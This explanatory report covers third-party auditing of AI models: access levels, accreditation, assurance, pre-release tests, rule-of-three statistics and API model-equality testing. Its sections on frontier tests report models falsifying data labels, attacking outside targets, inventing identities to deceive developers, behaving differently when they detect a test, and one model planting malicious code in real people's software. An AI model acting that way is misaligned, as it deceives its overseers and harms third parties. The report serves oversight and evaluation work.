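# Third-Party AI Auditing: Auditors' Access to Models, Their Accreditation and Who Pays Them

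## What a third-party AI audit is and what an auditor needs

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body checks an AI developer's models, safeguards or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Audits are meant to save customers, governments and the public from having to take the developer's word. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that openness alone could achieve this, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only a conclusion, much as a financial auditor sees a company's books while investors see the audit opinion.

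By 2022, academics, journalists and campaign groups were already probing automated systems from outside. That year, *Outsider Oversight* made an early case for designing a whole system of AI audits, with rules on the auditors' scope, independence, access and standards. It drew partly on audits of companies' environmental and social records, where conflicts of interest can spoil the results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that they knew of no widely adopted norms for auditing AI as of January 2024. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

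Demand for audits still rose in 2026, as policymakers, companies and advocates grew more concerned about AI's risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes their plans. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm that any slowdown in development was real, and that its rival OpenAI endorsed compulsory independent audits. Three US states have laid a foundation for audits of the most capable models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In December the White House announced that AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported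 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

### Internal, customer and third-party review

Marlow, an invented developer, sells a chatbot and has made two public promises. Its weapons promise is that the chatbot will not give anyone usable instructions for making a biological weapon. Its approval promise is that Marlow will not sell a new version until a safety committee has approved it in writing.

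When Marlow's own safety team checks these promises, that is an internal review, or first-party assessment. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, a consultant who acts for Marlow and under its control is also doing first-party work. If a hospital group is thinking of buying the chatbot and sends its own engineers to try it, that is a second-party review, because the hospital group has a user's interest in the product. Consumer protection regulators are also second parties. A third-party assessor, here called Keel, is independent of Marlow and has no interest in using the product.

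The ISO/IEC definition of a third party doesn't mention payment. Keel can bill Marlow and still be a third party, provided that Marlow does not control its work. Some AI research uses a different definition. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes any auditor under contract to the developer as a second party, including the big accountancy firms, and reserves "third party" for bodies with no such contract. A certifier can therefore describe an audit as third-party when an academic paper would call it second-party. From here on, this report uses "third-party" in the ISO/IEC sense and examines payment separately in each case.

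### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Suppose Keel sends the chatbot 2,000 questions about dangerous pathogens and gets a usable answer to 12 of them. This is an evaluation, which measures what a model can do or tends to do. Standards bodies would call it testing. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that testing yields information but does not include attestation, which is a statement that the product meets a requirement. Keel's test therefore doesn't establish whether 12 usable answers in 2,000 is an acceptable result.

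For an audit, someone has to set the requirements before the work starts. Keel would judge Marlow against Marlow's own promises. It would use the 2,000 questions as part of the evidence on the weapons promise, read the committee's minutes to check the approval promise, and then conclude whether Marlow had kept its promises. People often use the term "audit" more loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves it for work in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite outcome that others can act on, such as a pass or a fail. Plenty of work called auditing would not qualify, including studies by outsiders who test a product without special access.

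If Keel finds that Marlow meets a published standard, it may issue a certificate, which is a third-party statement that an organisation or product meets specified requirements. A buyer has to read the certificate's scope. A management system certificate covers how a company runs some part of its business. The hospital group could learn from one that Marlow has a working procedure for approving releases, but rather little about how the chatbot answers question 2,001. A certificate also doesn't, by itself, give the buyer any legal guarantee.

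In accreditation, a higher body examines Keel, not Marlow, and formally confirms that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. Developers can hold certificates, while accreditation is for auditors, laboratories and certifiers. No higher body accredits the accreditation bodies themselves. As Carnahan and Phelps explain, they declare their own compliance with the standard for their trade, and peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies examine one another, offers some further assurance.

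### How an auditor reaches a model

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters and monitoring, so most leading developers guard them closely. Customers instead use an API (application programming interface), through which a program sends inputs to the model and receives its outputs while the weights stay on the developer's machines. A public API is open to any customer who accepts the terms of use. Marlow could also open a private API for Keel alone that offers unreleased versions of the model or has some safeguards switched off.

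The usual vocabulary for what an auditor can see comes from software testing, and Casper and colleagues give the definitions that most later writers on AI audits follow:

- Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word.
- White-box access opens everything, including the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer), and lets the auditor change the model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples.

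Keel could examine the weapons promise differently at each level of access. With black-box access it can ask its 2,000 questions, but the number of possible questions is practically unlimited, so it may miss a rare phrasing that gets the model to give the instructions. Keel also cannot tell whether the model itself withholds the answer or a separate filter blocks it. With output probabilities, Keel can reword a question step by step to make a harmful answer more likely, even before one appears. With white-box access it can calculate which changes to the input would change the output most. It can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it still has the dangerous knowledge it refuses to share.

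Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They also worry that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the outputs on those questions without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system under audit and an AI system is easy to query repeatedly. The positions are compatible, since auditors could have black-box access as a minimum and still need more for a rigorous audit.

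Some forms of black-box access are also more useful than others. An auditor who can test only the commercial product may never learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts queries to a version without refusals, or with the filters off, as a valuable form of black-box testing. For Keel, testing the product on sale is the right way to check the weapons promise as Marlow worded it, while testing a version without the safeguards shows how much depends on them.

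Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. More access makes it easier for an auditor to rebuild the system from scratch, and even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. One compromise is structured access, in which outsiders run specified tests, including some on the model's internals, through a controlled interface without receiving the model. In the most permissive version, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights.

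### Documents, logs and people

To check the approval promise, Keel needs material about the company, because questioning the chatbot would not reveal whether Marlow's committee approved the last release. Much of the same material would also help Keel check the weapons promise. Brundage and colleagues list several dozen kinds, from architecture documents to casual conversations with employees. Training records show which versions of the model exist and what data went into them. With the internal test results, including the prompts and scoring rules, Keel could repeat a sample of the tests and see whether Marlow had published only the flattering results. The designs of the safeguards show where a filter is applied and what it does not cover, and incident logs record when it failed in real use. Minutes, approval emails and decision logs provide direct evidence of the committee's conduct.

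An auditor without this wider view can report a finding that is true but misleading. Brundage and colleagues describe a company whose public product is well controlled while a riskier version runs internally with broader permissions. They also describe drift, in which a company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit, so the system Keel examined is no longer the one people use.

Documents also have limits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Keel could read in Marlow's procedures that the committee meets before each launch, but would have to interview several members, and perhaps an engineer who was waiting for the decision, to learn whether the meeting was a real check or a formality.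 Auditors also need time to design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues, who sort access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, treat the length of an evaluation separately.

### Criteria and degrees of assurance

An auditor also needs criteria to audit against. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), which contains accountants' general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, defines criteria as the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the subject. It states that without suitable criteria, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. In its example, one assessor might measure customer satisfaction by counting resolved complaints and another by counting repeat purchases, and they could report different results for the same shop. Marlow's weapons promise is open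 to interpretation in the same way. Keel could count how often the chatbot refuses obvious requests, or it could measure whether a novice gets further with the chatbot than with a search engine, and Marlow might pass one test and fail the other.

Brundage and colleagues name three sources of audit criteria: the company's own policies, the law, and industry best practice. They want auditors to apply outside standards as well, because relying on a company's own policies rewards vagueness. A developer that promises only to have "thought about safety" will always pass. Measurement is difficult even with good criteria. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends.

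Auditors then have to state how sure they are, and the accountants' standard defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything found suggests a material misstatement. The model wording in *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, uses "in our opinion" for reasonable assurance and "nothing came to our attention" for limited assurance.

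In a reasonable-assurance report on the approval promise, Keel might write that, in its opinion, the committee approved every release in 2026 before it went on sale. To support that opinion, Keel would have to trace a substantial sample of releases, test how the approval step works, and compare Marlow's dates with outside evidence of when each version appeared. For limited assurance, Keel might talk to the committee, read a few sets of minutes, and report that nothing had come to its attention to suggest an unapproved release. The two conclusions sound alike to a layman, but the limited one could be honest even if Keel had not opened the file with the missing signature.

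Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because auditors work from samples and use judgement. Limited assurance ranges from barely more than trivial comfort to just short of reasonable assurance, so the standard requires the auditor to summarise the work done. ICAEW cautions that a light review of a company's half-year accounts is worth something because the auditor already knows the business from the annual audit and can rely on double-entry bookkeeping. The same review gives less comfort about a carbon footprint that one employee worked out on a spreadsheet, without that support. This caution seems to apply strongly to AI, since AI safety records are probably more like the spreadsheet than the company accounts at present. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which gives limited assurance.

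### Four questions for any audit

A badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Four questions help tell a strong audit from a weak one, whether it covers hiring software or the most capable chatbot on the market.

1. What could the auditor see? The answer takes in the kind of model access, the documents, the people and the time. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access and methods lay behind them.

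2. Who judged the auditor competent? It may have been an accreditation body, a government, the developer itself or nobody. The demands are high: in Chiodo's view, an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and any role without one goes unaudited.

3. Who chose and paid the auditor? Under the accountants' standard the client can be the company's management, but it can also be a legislature or the people who will use the report. Where the auditee chooses and pays, a fixed fee is only a partial cure, because the auditor may still hope for the next contract or fear losing access. ISO/IEC separates independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. Keel could have the one and lack the other.

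4. Who could read the result? Marlow's board might receive the full report, a regulator a confidential copy and the public a summary with passages removed. Brundage and colleagues accept redaction as a way to protect sensitive details, but they want even the published version to set out the audit's scope, its level of assurance and the reasoning behind its conclusions. If Marlow publishes only the word "passed", the hospital group is back to taking Marlow's word for what Keel examined.

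## Tests of frontier models before release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Several leading developers let a few outside organisations test these models before release. METR, an American non-profit, measures how much a model can do on its own, including how far it could speed up AI research. Apollo Research specialises in testing for deception, such as a model falsifying results while appearing to do its job. Two government bodies also test models: Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

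Most of this work is evaluation and not audit, and the developer decides afterwards whether to release the model.

### From agreement to publication

Third-party testing before release depends on the developer's consent. Charnock and colleagues list the legal safeguards a developer can ask for: a non-disclosure agreement, an engagement letter and agreed rules for the tests. By choosing whom to invite, the developer also decides, in effect, which private testers are competent. Government institutes have more standing, but they too have tested models under agreements with developers. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States.

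The tester then typically gets access through a private API. The results depend heavily on which version of the model is tested. The commercial version is trained to refuse dangerous requests and usually sits behind classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. A tester may get a "helpful-only" version without that training, or permission to switch the classifiers off. The tester may also get to read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, which can help show whether the model was unable to answer a dangerous question or declined to.

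OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the outside tests in fair detail. Apollo had three days with a near-final version, and on two of them it could run queries in bulk and read the chain of thought. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5.

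The UK institute wrote a new test for Astra, modelled on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software projects. Astra faced hard security challenges in a simulation where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. It took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some of the 60 runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the developers of a public project.

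The institute reported that it had too little time to analyze in depth how easily Astra could escape monitoring, and it did not complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from the API that the institute used. When OpenAI published the card on the day of the release, the institute was still running follow-up experiments to find out whether Astra attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake.

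Three days is short even by the standards of 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK institute had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year. A European code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With one to three weeks, Charnock and colleagues write, testers can usually run existing benchmarks and basic attacks, but don't have time to design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. The UK institute's new test for Astra shows that a prepared team can sometimes do more, but the institute still had little time to repeat the test and interpret the results.

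A longer testing window delays release, and the developer may keep changing the model while outsiders test it. OpenAI made a late change to GPT-5.5, which launched in April 2026. It said that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the safeguards on the released product worked.

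A developer may also review a tester's report before publication. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said none of its other published reports had needed approval. The requirement is understandable, since a tester who sees more secrets could leak more of them. But readers cannot tell whether such a review removed only secrets or also softened criticism, so it was valuable for METR to disclose the requirement.

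Some findings appear in the tester's own report and others only in a passage, sometimes very brief, in the developer's system card. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing of its Mythos 5 model was consistent with Anthropic's own view that the model remained well below the company's human engineers in AI research. It made a similar statement about Claude Fable 5.1. How much METR's agreement adds depends on what METR could see and how long it had. OpenAI's system card for Astra is more informative and includes some unflattering caveats. For example, Apollo believed that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developer intends.

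### Access levels AL1 to AL3

"External testing" can mean anything from questioning a model for three days to examining its internals for weeks, so Charnock and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary. They describe model access, model information and time frame separately, then combine them into three levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: queries before release, earlier training versions, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the tester's data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks words, classifier responses | White-box: activations and other internals, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines, direct access to classifiers |
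| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt and tools, brief statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | Tool configurations, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
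| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the results |

The boundaries differ slightly from those in the previous section. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, because a tester can submit new training examples through an API without seeing the weights. They count fine-tuning as white-box only when the tester also defines what the training rewards.

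AL1 supports basic assurance. It includes access to helpful-only versions of a model, which let a tester see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse requests, but the results still depend on the tester's skill at prompting.

At AL2 the tester can estimate rare behaviour more precisely. If a test question has a one-letter answer, a tester with black-box access has to ask it thousands of times to estimate how often the model picks the dangerous option. With output probabilities, the tester can read that figure directly. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. AL2 adds risks for the developer, because the probabilities reveal information about the model's design and a leaked record of how a tester got past the classifiers would be very useful to attackers.

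Testers with AL3 access can look for problems that may never show up in a model's outputs, and can check the developer's published results against the full internal reports. AL3 access also carries the most serious security risk. In the extreme case, someone with enough access to a model's internals could reconstruct part of it.

The information helps a tester decide where to look. If Keel, the fictional auditor from the previous section, knows that Marlow left virology papers in the training data, it can concentrate on virology. If Marlow discloses the system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation, Keel can see whether a refusal comes from those instructions. But more information is of little use without time to read it. Deeper model access can partly make up for a lack of time, because output probabilities give a precise estimate from fewer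 queries. A deliberately hidden fault is still hard to find from the outputs, however much documentation the tester has.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 access. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the UK institute and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with design details and known weaknesses. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Apollo had three days with Astra, less time than even AL1 requires, although it could read the chain of thought. The levels work better as a checklist than as a single grade, since a developer may meet AL2 on one criterion and miss AL1 on another.

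The main purpose of greater access is to avoid false negatives, in which a tester misses a dangerous ability. Tests of Astra's hacking ability suggest how much a tester can miss. Irregular, a security company, tried Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into a test version of a hardened browser after 29 hours, and into the official release after 12 more. The targets differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that readers should treat an outside tester's capability result as a lower bound, as OpenAI advises for all the evaluations in the card.

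### What a clean result proves

Suppose Keel sends Marlow's chatbot 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, and the chatbot refuses them all. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the chatbot fails on a share *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, Keel sets this chance at 5%:

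(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 queries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000.

A rate this low can still matter at scale. Suppose customers send Marlow's chatbot 10 million messages a day, and one in 10,000 asks about weapons. The bound then allows 0.3 failures a day across those 1,000 requests, or about one every three days. To lower the bound to one in a million, Keel would need to run 3 million queries without a failure. The query limits on an ordinary customer account are too low for this kind of testing, which is one reason testers ask for high-volume access.

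In Apollo's tests, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 control runs of the data-labelling task in which the prompt explained the harm they would do. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of false labels is 1.5 in 10,000, well below the 17 in 10,000 that Apollo saw without the explanation. The UK institute's samples were much smaller. Even if Astra had behaved perfectly in all 500 runs with the stricter instructions, the upper bound would have been 0.6%.

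The calculation assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs that matter. Apollo's bound therefore applies to one simulated task with one warning, and is weak evidence about a different task. Attackers also violate the assumption, because they search for a phrasing that works and then reuse it. A failure too rare for Keel to find could become common within a day of somebody posting it online. Tests can also overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because testers often choose harder questions than customers ask. Ten thousand rewordings of a hundred questions provide less information than 10,000 separate questions, and any failure that the grader misses makes the bound too low. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

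One more assumption lies behind the arithmetic, which is that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

### Models that notice the test

Researchers call a model evaluation-aware when it can distinguish a test from real use and adapts its behaviour accordingly. Signs of this often appear in the chain of thought, which may include remarks that a scenario looks artificial. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of its Astra samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo put little weight on its own reassuring results.

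A model may remark in its reasoning that it is being tested, but testers have to edit that reasoning to find out whether this awareness changed its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers cut the test-aware passages out of o3's reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers can't edit a model's reasoning in this way through an ordinary API.

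Reading the chain of thought may not be enough, because a model can recognize that it is in a test without writing so. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview with probes, which are simple detectors that pick out a concept from a model's activations. The written reasoning showed test awareness in 0.8% of cases, while the probes and a related method found unwritten awareness in 6.5%. Testers also learn less from written reasoning when a model can do more without it. The UK institute found that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, with a 50% success rate, without writing any reasoning. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under four minutes.

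Casper and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues also cite experiments by Che and colleagues (2025) on models with publicly downloadable weights. Altering the models' weights or activations helped to expose harmful abilities that questioning alone had missed. Test awareness adds a new reason for deeper access, because it casts doubt even on the behaviour that a black-box tester observes.

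Apollo proposes that outside evaluators receive at least the raw chain of thought, the model's activations, the relevant tools, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a developer can turn down the internal signals associated with test awareness, as Anthropic did with two of its models, Apollo says outsiders should be able to test with that adjustment too. It also says developers should give outsiders the same kinds of access as internal testers unless they can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. Apollo does such evaluations for a living, so it has an interest in wider access. But much of its evidence comes from the developers' own research, and Anthropic found somewhat more of certain kinds of misbehaviour after it turned the signals down.

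Apollo says that evaluators must assume test awareness materially affects every black-box result. The evidence doesn't fully support this. OpenAI re-ran 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff in a simulation, and its monitor flagged 53% fewer serious misaligned actions from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of test awareness, the gap was still about 57%. This check would miss awareness that never appears in the reasoning, so it only partly addresses Apollo's concern, but it suggests that some comparisons between models can remain valid despite test awareness.

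A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a good result unreliable, but it does not excuse a bad one. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

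### The developers' case for limits

Developers' objections to deeper access concern security, trade secrets and staff time. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more access, describe these objections. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one could lose its notes on how to defeat a classifier. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer's staff also have to build the special access, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the weeks before a launch, when the people who understand the model are busiest.

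The security objection has grown stronger as models have improved. OpenAI says Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI encrypts its stored copies of the model and restricts access even for its own staff. The attack during the UK institute's test also shows that outside testing can endanger third parties if the test environment is not properly sealed.

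Charnock and colleagues borrow precautions from other industries that already let inspectors see dangerous or secret things. An evaluator can work through an API or in a supervised room, on a temporary account that exposes only what the task requires and logs every action. Background checks and non-disclosure agreements can reduce some of the remaining risk, and a single liaison officer can save staff time. Sealed computing environments, which a later section covers, may eventually allow deeper tests without either side seeing the other's secrets.

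These measures address the objection about security better than the objection about staff time. Even with structured access, which lets the developer keep the weights, someone has to set up the interface for every model, and a developer racing to launch has little reason to wait. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of the reluctance comes from real danger and how much from launch schedules.

### The government testers

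On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the US government a larger role in pre-release testing. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". That decision depends only on cyber skills, so a model would not qualify for being unusually good at helping with biological weapons.

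The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine a covered model. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and the White House dropped that version after companies complained of overregulation. The final text provides for up to 30 days of access before the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, rather than before its public release.

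The order does not name CAISI. CAISI's parent institute has only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary, while the NSA makes the formal decision. This may bring in more expertise on hacking, but it also makes the results less visible to outsiders. The benchmarks are classified, and developers receive the assessments "as appropriate". In September the administration had still not published its AI security framework. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent organisations on the left and the right then signed a letter asking for its release.

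That same month, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before the model's release. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. OpenAI had let the institute test Astra only days earlier. People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Some in Britain feared that frontier models would end up being reviewed only in Washington.

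By 25 September the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had checked them. It said this was "because they're American companies", Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It reversed the request in October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) cites a *Telegraph* report that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

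Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". According to Bloomberg, no other government has put as much money into a body that routinely tests such models, but the institute's funding and expertise did not entitle it to see Mythos 5.1.

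## Audits through public APIs without the developer's agreement

Once a developer sells a model through a public API, anyone who accepts the terms of use can test it, including an institute that had no access before release. Outsiders decide what to examine and can publish without the kind of approval that METR needed from OpenAI for its report on GPT-5. Many groups can test the same model at once, in languages and on subjects that the developer's staff may not have thought of. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) lists weaknesses that outsiders had found in released systems by early 2024. Some safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and some researchers removed a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

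Such tests rarely amount to audits, but they can still contradict what a developer or a reseller tells its customers.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures how often leading models guess when they don't know a fact. It launched the test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The model answers without web search or other tools, and it may say that it doesn't know. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported in the first results that GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about half of all the questions wrongly (81% of the remaining 61%).

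In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm cut the test to 3,000 questions in October, dropping those that had become too easy, so later figures are not directly comparable. As of early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, so it guessed on more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

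These tests run through the developers' APIs, but not always public ones. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), an interview with the firm's founders, Micah Hill-Smith said that a developer sometimes provides a private endpoint, an API address that ordinary customers cannot use. The firm also runs its tests from accounts that the developer can't identify. Its charts mark the models that have no public API. Anyone with enough money could repeat the part of the test with public questions on the other models. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, which is some evidence that developers had not trained their models on the public questions.

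The firm's founders say nobody pays to appear in its public rankings. But the firm sells private benchmarking to AI companies, so a company it ranks may also be a customer.

### Which model an API serves

A customer who pays for a named model cannot see what produced the text they receive. The seller may be the developer, a cloud company that hosts a model with downloadable weights, or a reseller. It can save money by quantising the model, which means storing the weights with less precision, or by secretly answering with a cheaper one. Testing for either practice is closer to an audit than most work through public APIs, because the seller has made a specific claim that a test can contradict.

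Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. They chose Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, so that they could run a genuine copy for comparison. Their test works like this:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues mainly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue the paragraph.
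2. The auditor collects 250 answers from the genuine copy and 250 from the API, an average of ten per prompt. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. The auditor compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and scores each pair by how many positions hold the same character.
4. The auditor averages the scores for pairs from the genuine copy (*G*), pairs from the API (*A*) and mixed pairs with one answer from each (*M*). The distance between the two sources is *D* = *G* + *A* − 2*M*.
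5. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the auditor draws both samples from the genuine copy, computes *D*, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 1% of these values are as large as the value for the API, the API fails.

If the API serves the genuine model, the three averages should be about the same and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose instead that *G* is 0.20, *A* is 0.24 and *M* is 0.18. The answers from each source then resemble one another more than they resemble the other source's answers, and *D* is 0.08.

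In simulations with known alterations, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It almost always told different models apart, except for some closely related Llama models, which it distinguished about three times in four. It was much worse at detecting a mild loss of precision.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. One Perplexity endpoint differed from the genuine Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Every endpoint at Together AI passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

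A failed test doesn't prove that the seller swapped the model. The seller may instead have quantised it, added a hidden watermark to its output, or set it up incorrectly. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect the model's answers.

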